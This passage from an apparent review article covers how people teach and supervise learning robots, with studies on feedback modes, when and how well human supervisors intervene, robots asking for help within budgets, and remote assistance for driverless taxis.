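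Huang and colleagues' participants watched recordings, so the robot never reacted to what they told it, and they couldn't find out that a mode wasn't working and switch to another. They also couldn't give demonstrations or compare attempts. The researchers caution that the results may not apply to someone who teaches a robot in person over a longer period.

### What older studies found

People who lack the mode they want may use another in its place. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a virtual robot, to bake a cake. Participants could only send a reward between −1 and 1 and click on an object to show that the reward was about that object. They could not tell Sophie what to do, and the instructions described every reward as feedback on what Sophie had done.

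Many participants used object rewards to tell Sophie what to do next. The clearest evidence is that 15 of the 18 participants gave a positive reward to an empty bowl or baking tray on the shelf. Leaving these objects there is no part of baking a cake, so such a reward can only mean "use this". In interviews, many said they used object rewards to point out what Sophie should or shouldn't use next.

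Sophie's learning algorithm could not recognise this, because it ignored which object the person had clicked and treated every reward as feedback on what had just happened. If Sophie had just turned towards the shelf with the flour in her hand, a reward meant to draw her attention to the bowl would have reinforced that turn instead.

For a second version of the game, the researchers gave guidance its own mouse button. Right-clicking an object made Sophie choose an action that involved it, if one was available, and left-clicking still sent a reward. Beierling and colleagues cite this work by Thomaz and Breazeal as evidence that a separate guidance channel stops people from misusing rewards and improves learning. The number of training attempts fell by about 30% for expert teachers and 49% for non-experts. This is stronger evidence for guidance than anything in the minigolf study, although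 guidance in that study meant marking a stroke as a model rather than pointing to the next object.

In *Human Natural Instruction of a Simulated Electronic Student*, Kaochar, Torres Peralta and colleagues (2011) had twelve people teach a simulated drone to tell cargo boats from fishing boats and then scan the cargo boats for radiation. The teachers could choose among three methods: demonstrating a procedure with a series of commands, teaching a concept by labelling objects on a map, or rating the drone with one to three happy or frowning faces. A hidden person played the "student" and controlled the drone. The researchers wanted to see how people would teach a capable learner, because teachers in earlier work had resorted to something like programming once they noticed a system's limits.

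Most participants mixed the modes, but two used only demonstrations of procedures, and some tried to teach the whole task with labelled examples. Ratings were the least popular mode, and people gave most of them late, with 62.5% in the last third of the session and 7.5% in the first. The use of demonstrations hardly changed over the session. Kaochar and colleagues conclude that ratings are most useful for fine-tuning behaviour that a student has already learned in another way.

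People can train a robot better with a method that fits their habits less well. In another early experiment, 31 people each tried three ways of teaching a small humanoid robot to clear toy bugs off a table. The method that best matched how they naturally taught let them reward the robot's last action and narrow down its next one. But they trained the robot best with a method in which it asked for help when unsure and they chose an action from a list. Each person used every method for ten minutes in an assigned order, so the result shows how well the methods worked, not which ones people would have chosen.

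### What predicts a person's choice

No study has varied all the likely influences on choice in one experiment. The influence with the strongest evidence is what the person thinks the robot has got wrong. The salad study tested this directly, and the drone study fits it. At the start of the drone lessons, the student didn't know what a cargo boat was or what to do with one, and a frowning-face rating could not have taught it those things. Ratings became useful once the student could do most of the task. Huang and colleagues also cite a study in which people gave less instruction as artificial agents made fewer inappropriate responses.

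If the owner of the cup-carrying arm sees it tilt the cup, she is therefore likely to show or tell it what to do. Once it carries the cup well, she will probably switch to ratings. If it puts the cup in the oven, she may press "bad" unless the controls let her explain what an oven is for.

People most likely avoided demonstrations in minigolf because they took more effort. To give one, people had to enter a separate mode and take hold of a robot arm, while a heart or an eraser took one click. Beierling and colleagues add that some people may have found the arm intimidating or not seen what a demonstration would achieve. The drone study supports the effort explanation, because demonstrations there took only a few on-screen commands and most people used them. But the tasks also differed, and nobody has varied the effort needed for the same demonstration while offering other ways to intervene.

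People's choice of method depends on how much effort it takes compared with the alternatives. Vanc and colleagues' participants found moving the arm by hand easy compared with other ways to demonstrate, but the minigolf players avoided it when they could click instead. The choice also depends on the purpose. The students in the study by Li and colleagues favoured different devices for a single task and for a large dataset.

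Low effort also explains why how often people use a control is a poor measure of how much they like it. In minigolf, the exploration slider had the largest share of uses but the lowest ranking, and people most often gave "not useful" as their reason for ranking it low. Moving a slider takes almost no effort, so people may keep trying it without believing it helps.

People also seem to prefer controls whose effect they can predict. Participants rated speed clearly more usable than exploration, and 15 of the 16 used the speed control. They could see the result of raising the speed in the next stroke, whereas raising exploration made the strokes vary more, some of them for the worse, and people can't easily tell which differences the slider caused.

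Fallbacks show the same preference within a single mode. Fourteen people saved at least one stroke, but only eight ever loaded one. Beierling and colleagues suggest that this is because saving protects a good result at no obvious risk, while loading discards everything the arm has learned since, and the person can't know whether it was about to improve. Some people may also have had nothing to undo. Even with few loads, the save button may have been useful because it made people more willing to experiment.

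People may give up a control when it has no visible effect. Many of Sophie's teachers tried object rewards at first, then stopped because the rewards "did not seem to be working". The algorithm did in fact ignore the object. About 70% of all rewards were positive, and most participants favoured praise even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie still made many mistakes. They may have wanted to motivate her, but Thomaz and colleagues suspected that they also felt she ignored negative rewards. The researchers therefore planned to make her undo her last action after criticism where possible, so that people could see that the criticism had an effect.

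In Thomaz and colleagues' study, by contrast, the number of rewards people gave per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected it to fall as the novelty wore off. Participants said they had noticed the feedback was helping, even though Sophie, the agent they were training, didn't respond at once. So feedback doesn't need an immediate effect for people to keep giving it, as long as they can eventually connect the effect to what they did.

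There is weaker evidence that people choose a method because it gives them a sense of control. Beierling and colleagues think guidance was popular partly because it made people feel in charge, but they didn't measure this feeling. Tarakli and Di Nuovo measured perceived control in *User Perception of Teachable Robots* (2023), where 138 young adults each watched videos of a small robot. In the videos, a person taught the robot by giving good/bad signals or by stating preferences, or the robot downloaded a program without any teaching.

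Viewers found both ways of teaching equally easy to use, and easier than the download. Good/bad signals made the robot seem more responsive than the download did, while preferences made it seem about as responsive. This is weak evidence against relying on preferences, because the teacher gave good/bad signals to a real robot but compared simulated clips to give preferences. Perceived control was also higher when the robot sorted objects than in the other tasks. None of the viewers taught the robot, so the study measured how teaching looks to an observer, which may differ from how it feels to the teacher.

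A more direct way to study control is to let people choose between answering questions and searching for themselves. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), participants designed signals for Kuri, a small home robot that was helping them find items. Each signal combined a video on the robot's screen, a sound and a head movement. Participants could pick their favourite of three options the system offered or browse on their own, and the researchers recorded their browsing as data for learning. Signals suit this kind of study because people's tastes differ and researchers don't have to give them a goal. In minigolf the researchers did set the goal, so a person's choice of mode partly reflects what she thought would score.

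Personal style limits all of these predictions. Tarakli and Di Nuovo found that personality, particularly extraversion and intellect, influenced which way of teaching people preferred. Beierling and colleagues found such varied strategies that they could not link any combination of modes to success. In their earlier minigolf studies, some people cared more about a graceful swing than about getting the ball in the hole. Such a person may mark a stroke as guidance even if it misses.

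## When people step in, and how good their interventions are

Recent studies of people supervising robots cast doubt on three assumptions that researchers often make when they train robots on human interventions: that people step in as soon as the robot makes a mistake, that they then do better than the robot, and that they are satisfied with the robot's behavior the rest of the time.

### What supervisors did in the Q-OIL study

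Before designing Q-OIL, the algorithm that gives a small bonus for takeovers, Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded how people supervise a learning robot. Eight people who knew how to operate robots remotely each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks. They watched two camera views and could take over with a SpaceMouse at any moment. People controlled about 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 steps in the 24 training runs.

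To judge these takeovers, the researchers trained a reference policy for each task and a value function V*, which estimates how close a state is to success. With a single discounted reward at the end, V* is roughly γ^d, where d is the number of steps a good policy would still need. With γ = 0.99, a state 40 steps from success has a value of 0.67, and one 30 steps away has a value of 0.74.

When people took over, the robot's current action was about as good, compared with the best one available, as at other times. But the preceding steps differed, with the value levelling off or falling. This suggests that the owner of the cup-carrying arm would tolerate one awkward movement but step in once the arm had fumbled at the handle for a while. The pattern held for all eight participants. However, the paper describes them as intervening when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little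 progress. If the researchers had told them to intervene in those cases, that would explain part of the finding.

The takeovers were often poor. Depending on the participant, the person's action had a higher estimated value than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, where chance would give 50%. The researchers also scored each whole takeover by dividing the number of steps it took off the remaining task by the number of steps it lasted. For example, a ten-step takeover that brings the arm from 40 steps away to 34 scores 0.6. The reference policy would score about 1, and 83% of takeovers scored lower. About 30% scored below zero, meaning the robot ended up further from success than when the person took over.

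A third measure, the time to success after the person's action divided by the time after the best action, averaged 3.16 for takeovers and 1.91 for demonstrations. These ratios probably make the interventions look worse than they were. The measure rates one action at a time and assumes perfect control afterwards, so a poor action should usually add only a step or two. An average of 3.16 therefore suggests that many takeover actions happened very close to the goal, were hard to undo, or received a bad value estimate.

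By the end of training, the robot's policy favored different actions from the ones people had shown it in the same states, although both people and policy succeeded in roughly 70–80% of attempts. Teegavarapu and colleagues think that people and the robot had settled on different methods, such as gripping an object from the left or from the right. A supervisor can see what the arm does but not what it is about to learn, so she may set back its training by steering it to the left of a cup when it has nearly mastered the right, even if her method is sound.

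### Modelling the decision to step in

Training robots with real people is slow, so researchers test most algorithms on simulated supervisors. In the simulations by Luo and colleagues, the supervisor steps in with a fixed probability whenever the robot's current action falls short of the expert's by more than a set gap. They acknowledged that real people may not behave like this. Teegavarapu and colleagues replaced the rule with a progress-based one, in which the probability of a takeover at step t is

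g = α if V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k}) < δ, and g = β otherwise.

k is how many steps the supervisor looks back, and δ is the least progress she will accept over those steps. She takes over with probability α when progress falls short, and with probability β when it doesn't. The researchers took α and β from the rates in their data and searched for the k and δ that best predicted the takeovers, using the same values for all people and tasks.

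For example, suppose k = 10, δ = 0.03, α = 0.2 and β = 0.02, and the arm is 40 steps from placing the cup. The table compares three ways the next ten steps could go. The rule based on the current action has a threshold of 0.01.

| The next ten steps | Steps left | Progress in value | Largest shortfall of one action | Progress-based rule | Current-action rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The arm moves well throughout | 30 | 0.07 | 0 | 2% chance per step | No reaction |
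| It jerks once, losing two steps, then moves well | 32 | 0.06 | 0.013 | 2% chance per step | May step in at the jerk |
| It stands still for eight steps | 38 | 0.01 | 0.007 | 20% chance per step | No reaction |

Stalling never leads to a takeover under the current-action rule, however long it lasts, because standing still for any single step does almost no harm. Under the progress-based rule, another five steps of stalling would have a 67% chance of leading to a takeover, compared with 10% if the arm were moving well.

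On data not used to fit the rules, the progress-based rule detected 61% of the moments when people were intervening, and 17.5% of its alarms were correct. The current-action rule detected 45%, with 11% of its alarms correct. Random guessing at the rate people intervened scored 8% on both measures. Because most of its alarms were false, the progress-based rule describes when people become more likely to step in but can't predict a particular takeover.

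The researchers also checked whether the simulated supervisor would lead to the same conclusions as real ones. Ranking six algorithms by final success gave the same order with the progress-based supervisor as in the four-person test of Q-OIL, a Spearman correlation of 1. This correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an algorithm's two ranks and n is the number of algorithms.

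Six algorithms can be ranked in 720 ways, so an exact match is unlikely to be pure luck, but the test is small. Swapping two neighbours in the ranking would lower the correlation to 0.94. Another four people might well have produced such a swap, since HIL-SERL and RLIF both failed to learn and their order may mean little. Three of the six algorithms are also versions of Q-OIL: the full method, one without its copying term, and one without its bonus. The match supports using this supervisor to compare similar methods on similar tasks, but gives little support for wider use.

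The choice of simulated supervisor affects which algorithm looks best. HG-DAgger did relatively well with the current-action supervisor, and HIL-SERL improved with a supervisor that stepped in at random. A comparison with only one simulated supervisor may therefore favour whichever algorithm works well with that supervisor.

### What the person expects the robot to do

A supervisor often has to act before she sees the robot's next movement. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, therefore model what she expects it to do. If a robot moves quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a counter, she will probably step in because she expects it to hit the jar. She is less likely to do so if the jar is plastic. For a given action a that she would take herself, the probability that she intervenes is

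Φ(Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c).

Q(s, a) is the value of her own action, and E[Q(s, a′)] is the average value of the actions she expects from the robot. c reflects how much trouble it is to intervene. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 0.5. The full model averages this probability over the actions she might choose, with better actions more likely.

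Suppose the owner's action is worth 2, she expects the arm's to be worth 0.5, and c is 1. She then intervenes with probability Φ(0.5) = 0.69. If she comes to trust the arm and expects 1.5, the probability falls to Φ(−0.5) = 0.31. It also falls to 0.31 if she still expects 0.5 but more awkward controls raise c to 2. A robot that observes only how often she intervenes can't distinguish increased trust from more awkward controls.

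MILE trains two networks together, one for the robot's policy and one for the person's expectation. It also learns from the steps where the person does nothing, assuming that the robot's behaviour there was good enough. On a real arm fitting an octagonal block through a hole, it reached 80% success after four rounds of three attempts each, while the methods it was compared with barely improved. However, MILE had an advantage in the simulations because the simulated people followed its own formula.

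Ten people then supervised the same real task. MILE predicted their interventions better than a standard neural network or always predicting that nobody would step in, which would usually be right because people intervened only 30–40% of the time. Korkmaz and Bıyık admit that their model considers only the current state, so it misses people who wait to see whether the robot recovers. It also assumes that people know what the robot will do. The progress-based rule accounts for this waiting but not for what people expect the robot to do, and it needs a value function for a task that somebody has already solved.

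The timing of an intervention may also help a robot infer what the person wants. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, trained a network to predict when people would correct a robot arm, given its path so far and a possible goal. The robot can then use these predictions to estimate how likely each goal is from when a correction comes. For example, if a correction at a given moment is three times as likely when the person wants the upper of two shelves as when she wants the lower, the upper shelf has a probability of 75%, with no other evidence. Timing improved early guesses about the goal, when the person had only just taken hold of the arm, but added little to precise estimates once she had let go.

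### Novices, experts and the robot's record

Teegavarapu and colleagues' participants all had experience with remote control, so their patience may not be typical. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 novices, 11 people with some robotics knowledge and 5 experienced operators. Each watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels and run into trouble at a planned point in each one. They could help once per tunnel by placing a waypoint, a spot on the map for the robot to drive to. Everyone saw the same recording until they intervened, and the researchers then simulated what the robot would have done next.

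Novices stepped in earliest, at obvious signs such as a pause or a nearby wall. Intermediate and experienced operators waited until closer to the planned failure. One intermediate participant gave a stuck robot 10 to 20 seconds because it sometimes freed itself. The robot explored more ground after help from experienced or intermediate operators than it did alone, while help from novices made no significant difference. Experienced operators also pointed the robot away from trouble more reliably, so the study doesn't show how much of the benefit came from waiting and how much from better waypoints.

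In one tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. Its only serious mistake there came late in the mission, and few participants noticed it. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their skill. Novices rated theirs at 7.0 out of 10, experienced operators at 6.8 and intermediates at 4.2, though only 19 of the 27 participants answered.

People could intervene only once per tunnel, so they had a reason to save the intervention, and experienced operators may have understood this best. The analysis also appears to count each person's four missions as independent evidence, which overstates the certainty of the differences. Still, novices behaved as if they had a higher δ or a shorter k than the others, and a model with the same settings for everyone would not capture this difference.

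The robot's record also matters. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people each supervised 64 trials in which an arm placed coloured shapes in matching holes. Left alone, the arm would have succeeded in 75% of trials for half of the participants and 25% for the rest. Its movements were predictable (short and direct), legible (exaggerated to reveal the target early) or illegible (starting towards a wrong target). Ten people were assigned to each of the six combinations of success rate and movement type. Participants believed that the arm was learning from them, but it followed fixed plans.

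People corrected the good robot earlier than the poor one, although the researchers had expected them to trust the good robot and correct it later. With predictable movements, 14% of the path remained when people took hold of the good robot, compared with 5% for the poor one. With legible movements, the figures were 16% and 4%. People also corrected the good robot unnecessarily more often, stepping in on 9.8% of the trials that would have succeeded anyway, compared with 2.0% for the poor robot. The researchers suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt.

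They also report that people withheld necessary corrections for 11.3% of the poor robot's failures but only 2.8% of the good robot's. These percentages don't fit the rest of the paper. In 100 trials, the poor robot would fail 75 times without help. If people missed 11.3% of those failures, about 8 would go uncorrected, along with 24 or 25 successes. Failures would then make up about a quarter of the uncorrected trials, but the paper puts that share at 4.1%.

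The percentages do fit if the two measures were swapped. People would then have missed 4.1% of the poor robot's failures and 7.1% of the good robot's, and failures would make up 11.3% of the poor robot's uncorrected trials and 2.8% of the good robot's. The paper's count of corrections for the poor robot also fits this reading better. This reading reverses the published conclusion and supports the researchers' original prediction that people overlook more failures by a competent robot. The difference disappears when the analysis excludes the first eight trials, perhaps because people had by then learned what to expect.

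The same study tested whether people trade effort against precision, as methods for learning from pushes commonly assume. The researchers compared how hard and how long people pushed with how accurately they positioned the gripper. The correlation was at most 0.18 and close to zero in four of the six groups, including all three with the good robot. The researchers count this as support for the assumption, but even a correlation of 0.18 accounts for only about 3% of the variation, so designers can't infer from a hard push that the correction is precise.

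### What it means when nobody steps in

In the Q-OIL data, people left the robot alone for about 160,000 of the 200,000 steps. HG-DAgger discards such steps, while other methods treat them as approval. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) describes one such method, Expert Intervention Learning, which reinforces whatever the agent does in states without an intervention. The method counts states as bad from shortly before a takeover until shortly before the person hands back control.

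If silence means approval, it supplies a large amount of training data without extra work from the person. But the system has to estimate how long the person waited before stepping in. Suppose the owner watches the arm fumble for 15 steps before she takes over, and the system marks only the last 5 as bad. It then stores the other 10 as examples to repeat. The experienced operators in the tunnel study, who waited longest, would cause the most errors of this kind.

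The robot's failure rate also affects how far silence can be trusted. On the corrected reading of the shape-sorting study, people missed a smaller share of the poor robot's failures, yet its uncorrected trials were four times as likely to be failures, simply because it failed so often. Treating silence as approval is therefore riskiest early in training. (The researchers give the opposite advice, to trust silence less when the robot is competent, but it rests on the percentages that seem to have changed places.)

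Someone who isn't watching gives no information by staying silent. If the owner in the earlier two-goal example watches only half the time, her silence should lower the probability that she wants the cup kept upright from 0.50 to 0.39, not to 0.14. A system that can tell whether she is looking could give less weight to silent steps when she isn't, or ignore them.

Resignation does more damage than lapses of attention, which scatter false approvals across the data. An owner who has corrected the same tilt ten times without effect may stop trying, as many of Sophie's teachers did when their object rewards seemed to do nothing. The false approvals are then concentrated on the faults that the robot is worst at fixing, and training would reinforce those faults. If corrections suddenly stop while the robot's behaviour stays the same, the owner may have given up, and the system should set the uncorrected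 steps aside until someone has checked them.

A person may also see that something is wrong but not know how to fix it. In MILE's formula, she stays out if her own action is no better than what she expects from the robot, so her silence doesn't imply that the robot is doing well. If the owner can only push the arm, her silence while it struggles with a child-proof lid may mean that no push would help, by the reasoning behind Jeon and colleagues' meta-choice. Storing those steps as good examples would teach the arm to keep struggling, while leaving them unlabelled lets it go on searching.

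People may also go silent after the agent succeeds. MacGlashan and colleagues describe a teaching strategy in which people save effort by praising a good action less and less as the agent adopts it. This silence would mislead TAMER just as fading praise would.

Designers can reduce this ambiguity by telling people how the system will interpret silence. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015), 26 people trained an agent in a Pac-Man game. The instructions they were given and the way their silence was interpreted both affected how useful the data were. Instructions can stop a careful supervisor from approving something by accident, though they can't keep people attentive.

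## When the agent asks for help or chooses the kind of help

Under human gating, people can miss failures, as most participants in the tunnel study did late in one mission. Someone supervising several robots also has to look away from the rest whenever she helps one.

In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), ten people each supervised three simulated arms at once. Each arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. When participants watched all three arms and decided when to take over, the arms placed 5.1 rings on average in the time allowed. When the arms used ThriftyDAgger to ask for help, they placed 9.2, and participants could play a memory game between requests. With two older methods in which the arms also decided when to ask, they placed only 5.1 and 3.0, so letting the arms ask helps only if they ask at the right moments.

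### Asking for a takeover within a budget

ThriftyDAgger starts from a policy cloned from demonstrations and a budget, which is the share of steps at which the supervisor is willing to receive a request. It then works as follows:

1. It measures novelty as the variance of the actions that several versions of the policy propose, each trained on a different random sample of the data.
2. It measures risk as 1 minus another network's estimate of the chance that the arm will reach its goal, counting later success for less.
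3. The arm requests a takeover if either novelty or risk exceeds its threshold.
4. The person steers until her actions are close to the ones the policy would choose and the risk has fallen below a second, lower threshold.
5. The system adds her actions to the training data and updates the policy after each attempt.

If the arm asked for help only in novel states, it would not ask in familiar but difficult ones, such as when it must place a cup between two others on a shelf. Estimated risk alone is unreliable in unfamiliar states, because the network has no training data on how they turn out. The lower threshold for handing back control keeps the arm from resuming too early and asking for help again a moment later.

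The budget determines the novelty and risk thresholds for asking. With a budget of 1%, each threshold is set so that 99% of the states visited so far fall below it. But either threshold can trigger a request, so the total can reach 2%. In the ring task, novelty triggered requests at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%, nearly twice the budget in total. A designer who needs a firm limit should therefore set each threshold using half the budget.

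Hoque and colleagues define the supervisor's burden as C × (L + I), where C is the number of takeovers, L is the time taken to switch to the robot and back, and I is the number of steps the supervisor controls the robot each time. In training, ThriftyDAgger needed 0.88 takeovers and 43.6 human actions per successful attempt, compared with 3.89 takeovers and 19.8 actions for SafeDAgger, an older method. ThriftyDAgger's burden is therefore lower only if each switch takes longer than about 8 steps. A switch is likely to take that long for someone who has to stop cooking to help, but not for someone already sitting at the controls.

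After training, the simulated arm succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts with ThriftyDAgger, 57 with HG-DAgger and 24 with SafeDAgger. Removing either the novelty or the risk measure reduced ThriftyDAgger's successes to 49. A real surgical robot that had to route a cable around pegs succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts with ThriftyDAgger and 10 with HG-DAgger, a gap too small to show that either method is better.

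### Where to set the threshold

The experiments used only a 1% budget, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose the cup-carrying arm can ask for help at 1,000 separate moments, and without help it would drop a cup at 50 of them. If the arm asks, the owner always prevents the drop. The last column adds 1 penalty point for each request and 10 for each dropped cup.

| Budget | Requests | Drops prevented | Drops missed | Needless requests | Total cost |
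|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 16 | 34 | 4 | 360 |
| 5% | 50 | 32 | 18 | 18 | 230 |
| 10% | 100 | 43 | 7 | 57 | 170 |
| 20% | 200 | 48 | 2 | 152 | 220 |

The 10% budget is the best here, although more than half of its requests are unnecessary. Raising the budget to 20% would prevent five more drops but add 100 interruptions. The 5% budget would be best if a dropped cup were only as bad as three interruptions, and the 20% budget would be best if it were as bad as 30.

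If the arm's risk estimates are accurate, the owner can skip the budget and have the arm ask for help whenever the chance of a drop times the harm from a drop exceeds the harm from an interruption. If a drop is 10 times as bad as an interruption, the arm would ask whenever the chance of a drop is above 10%. It would then ask less often as it improves, whereas with a fixed budget, an arm that hardly ever drops anything would keep asking about its riskiest moments. Hoque and colleagues suggest changing the budget over time, for example by lowering it at night or after training.

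A robot that plans with a language model can apply a threshold to its options. The model assigns a probability to each possible next step, and the system discards the unlikely ones. If the owner says "put the cup away" and both the shelf and the dishwasher remain, the robot asks which she means. The designer can choose the cut-off using past instructions whose meaning is known, so that the right option remains in, say, 90% of them. This rate should hold for new instructions only if they resemble the old ones. (Coding agents also ask clarifying questions.)

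### Choosing the kind of help

A takeover gets the arm out of trouble, but other kinds of help may teach it more about what the owner wants. Palan and colleagues (2019) proposed DemPref in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*. DemPref collects demonstrations first and then asks preference questions. The demonstrations give the robot a rough idea of the person's reward, which it uses to choose pairs of trajectories for the person to compare. For example, a shaky demonstration may show that the owner wants the cup on the shelf but not whether she cares about speed. The arm can then show her a slow carry and a fast one and ask which she prefers.

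In simulations, DemPref learned more efficiently than a method that asked only preference questions. People in a user study also preferred it to a standard method that inferred the reward from demonstrations alone. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) presents a proof that the most efficient order is demonstrations first, then well-chosen comparisons. But Ghosal and colleagues' simulations suggest this may not hold for someone who demonstrates badly.

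DemPref fixes the order in advance. In 2022, Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, in *INQUIRE*, let the robot choose before each question whether to request a demonstration, a correction, a preference or a good/bad signal. The robot keeps a set of goals the person might have and calculates how much information each possible question would provide on average:

information = average over goals w of Σ P(c | w) · log₂(P(c | w) / P(c)).

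The sum runs over the possible answers c. P(c | w) is the probability of an answer if the person has goal w, and P(c) is its average probability across all the goals. Suppose two goals are equally likely, and the owner would prefer the slow carry with probability 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other. Asking her to compare the two carries would provide 0.53 bits of information about her goal. If the probability were 0.9 under both goals, the question would provide no information.

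The researchers tested INQUIRE on four simulated problems, including landing a spacecraft and arranging pizza toppings. On average, it learned better than DemPref and than agents that used only one kind of question. Its advantage was clearest when every question had to start from the same situation, so repeated demonstrations would have been nearly identical.

When every question was assumed to take the teacher equal effort, INQUIRE usually requested one demonstration and then switched to preferences, the same order DemPref uses. But DemPref always collected three demonstrations and used a different rule to choose its preference questions, so the comparison doesn't show how much of INQUIRE's advantage came from choosing the type of question freely. The simulated teacher also made no deliberate mistakes, and the robot assumed that every kind of answer was equally reliable. Fitzgerald and colleagues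 recommend using a separate rationality coefficient, β, for each kind of answer.

INQUIRE can also take the person's effort into account. The researchers rated the effort, which they call cost, at 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a preference and 5 for a good/bad signal. They say the method maximises information relative to effort, but their formula divides information by the logarithm of the rating, which can change the choice. Suppose a demonstration would provide 1.2 bits, a preference 0.7 and a good/bad signal 0.4. Dividing by the ratings gives 0.06, 0.07 and 0.08, so the robot should ask for the good/bad signal. Dividing by their natural logarithms gives 0.40, 0.30 and 0.25, so INQUIRE would request the demonstration.

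The logarithm also makes the choice depend on the unit used to measure cost. If the 5 stood for seconds and a designer converted it to 0.08 minutes, its logarithm would be negative and the rule would no longer work. Dividing by the cost itself avoids this problem.

### How people react to being asked

A robot that asks many questions can learn quickly and still be unpleasant to teach. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010), 24 people taught Simon, a humanoid robot, to recognise figures made of two paper shapes, such as a "house" with a pink triangle above a square. Each person taught Simon under four conditions: Simon never asked questions, asked after every example, asked only when useful examples had become scarce or the teacher's last one had added nothing, or asked only when the teacher invited a question.

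When Simon never asked questions, only six of the 24 people taught it the figure exactly. All three kinds of questioning led to better learning, with no significant difference between them. When Simon asked after every example, people felt they had less control than in the other versions, and some complained of being bombarded. Others found it easy, and one person said, "I didn't have to think." But a teacher who just follows the robot's questions may lose track of what the robot knows.

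When choosing between the two more restrained versions, two-thirds of people preferred inviting Simon's questions to letting it decide when to ask. These preferences are only a rough guide. Everyone began with the version without questions and each version used a different figure, so some people may have liked a version because they had practised or because its figure was easy.

People answered the largest share of Simon's questions when he asked constantly, although the researchers had expected them to answer a larger share when he asked fewer. One reason is that Simon could ask to replace only one shape at a time, so some questions taught him nothing and were only steps towards a useful one. People often declined these questions, which made up a larger share of the total in the restrained versions. But they declined a larger share of the useful questions when he asked constantly.

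Questions that are useful to a robot can be hard for people to answer. *Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning* argues that choosing questions only for their learning value can slow teachers down or lead them to make more mistakes. *Here's What I've Learned* (2022) adds that such questions can seem arbitrary and misleading. If a robot arm shows its owner two clumsy ways to carry a cup, she may conclude that it has learned nothing, even though her choice between them would resolve its remaining uncertainty.

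In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz compared three kinds of question a robot could ask: requests for a label, requests for a demonstration, and questions about a feature, such as whether a cup has to stay upright. Georgia Tech reports that 72% of participants considered the feature questions the smartest.

In a mixed scheme, the robot shows where it needs help, but the person still decides what to teach. Sakr, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Can Everyday Users Efficiently Teach Robots by Demonstrations?*, gave 24 novices a headset that showed where a robot was most uncertain. The novices practised with this guidance and then taught a new task without it. Their teaching efficiency, measured as the share of test points the robot handled divided by the number of demonstrations, rose by up to 198% on the new task. In the best case, they would need about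 a third as many demonstrations for the same coverage.

Another option is to teach people how to choose good examples. In *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners* (2014), Cakmak and Thomaz found that such instructions substantially improved people's teaching. A good teacher can be faster than any robot that asks questions, because she already knows the answer. Suppose the arm has to learn which of 64 whole-degree angles is the steepest safe tilt for a cup. It needs six yes/no questions if it halves the range each time. Its owner can give it the same information in two examples, such as "20 degrees is fine" and "21 degrees spills".

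### Remote assistance for driverless cars

Driverless taxi companies use agent gating on public roads. When a car meets a situation it can't interpret confidently, such as an unusual road closure, it sends a request to a remote worker, who looks at the scene and answers a question or suggests a path. This is guidance rather than a takeover, because the worker usually can't steer or brake.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a fleet of 3,000 cars and about 70 remote workers on duty at any time in February 2026. That is about one worker for every 43 cars, although not all the cars are on the road at once. Nobody could watch 43 cars continuously. Waymo's workers instead answer one car's request and then return to a shared pool.

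In early 2026, companies described in letters to US Senator Edward Markey how people remotely assist their self-driving vehicles. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, wrote that a truck decides whether it can safely follow a suggestion, and can pull off the road if nobody answers. May Mobility wrote that its workers can also approve driving choices the vehicle proposes. Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort, starting from a standstill and at no more than 10 miles per hour.

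Guidance tolerates delays better than remote driving does, because the car still handles braking and collision avoidance while it waits. Waymo's median one-way delay is 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. According to Waymo's letter, an answer takes seconds on average, and cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before the answer arrives. This suggests that the cars ask readily, which has little downside while enough workers are free.

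When many cars ask for help at once, the answers can be delayed, as happened during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes they ask a worker to confirm that they can go, and they wait for the answer. According to Waymo's filing on the California Public Utilities Commission's website, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and the delays added to congestion.

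Backlogs can grow quickly. Suppose ten workers each need 30 seconds to answer a car's request, so they can answer 20 a minute. If 30 requests arrive every minute, the queue grows by ten a minute. After an hour, 600 cars would be waiting, and the next one to ask would wait half an hour. A budget based on ordinary days can't prevent this, because a power cut makes many cars uncertain at the same time.

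Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so workers might have had to free them in a particular order. A system that handles each request separately can't easily do that. As a precaution, Zoox says it will reduce the number of available robotaxis or bring in more workers if its remote staff become too busy.

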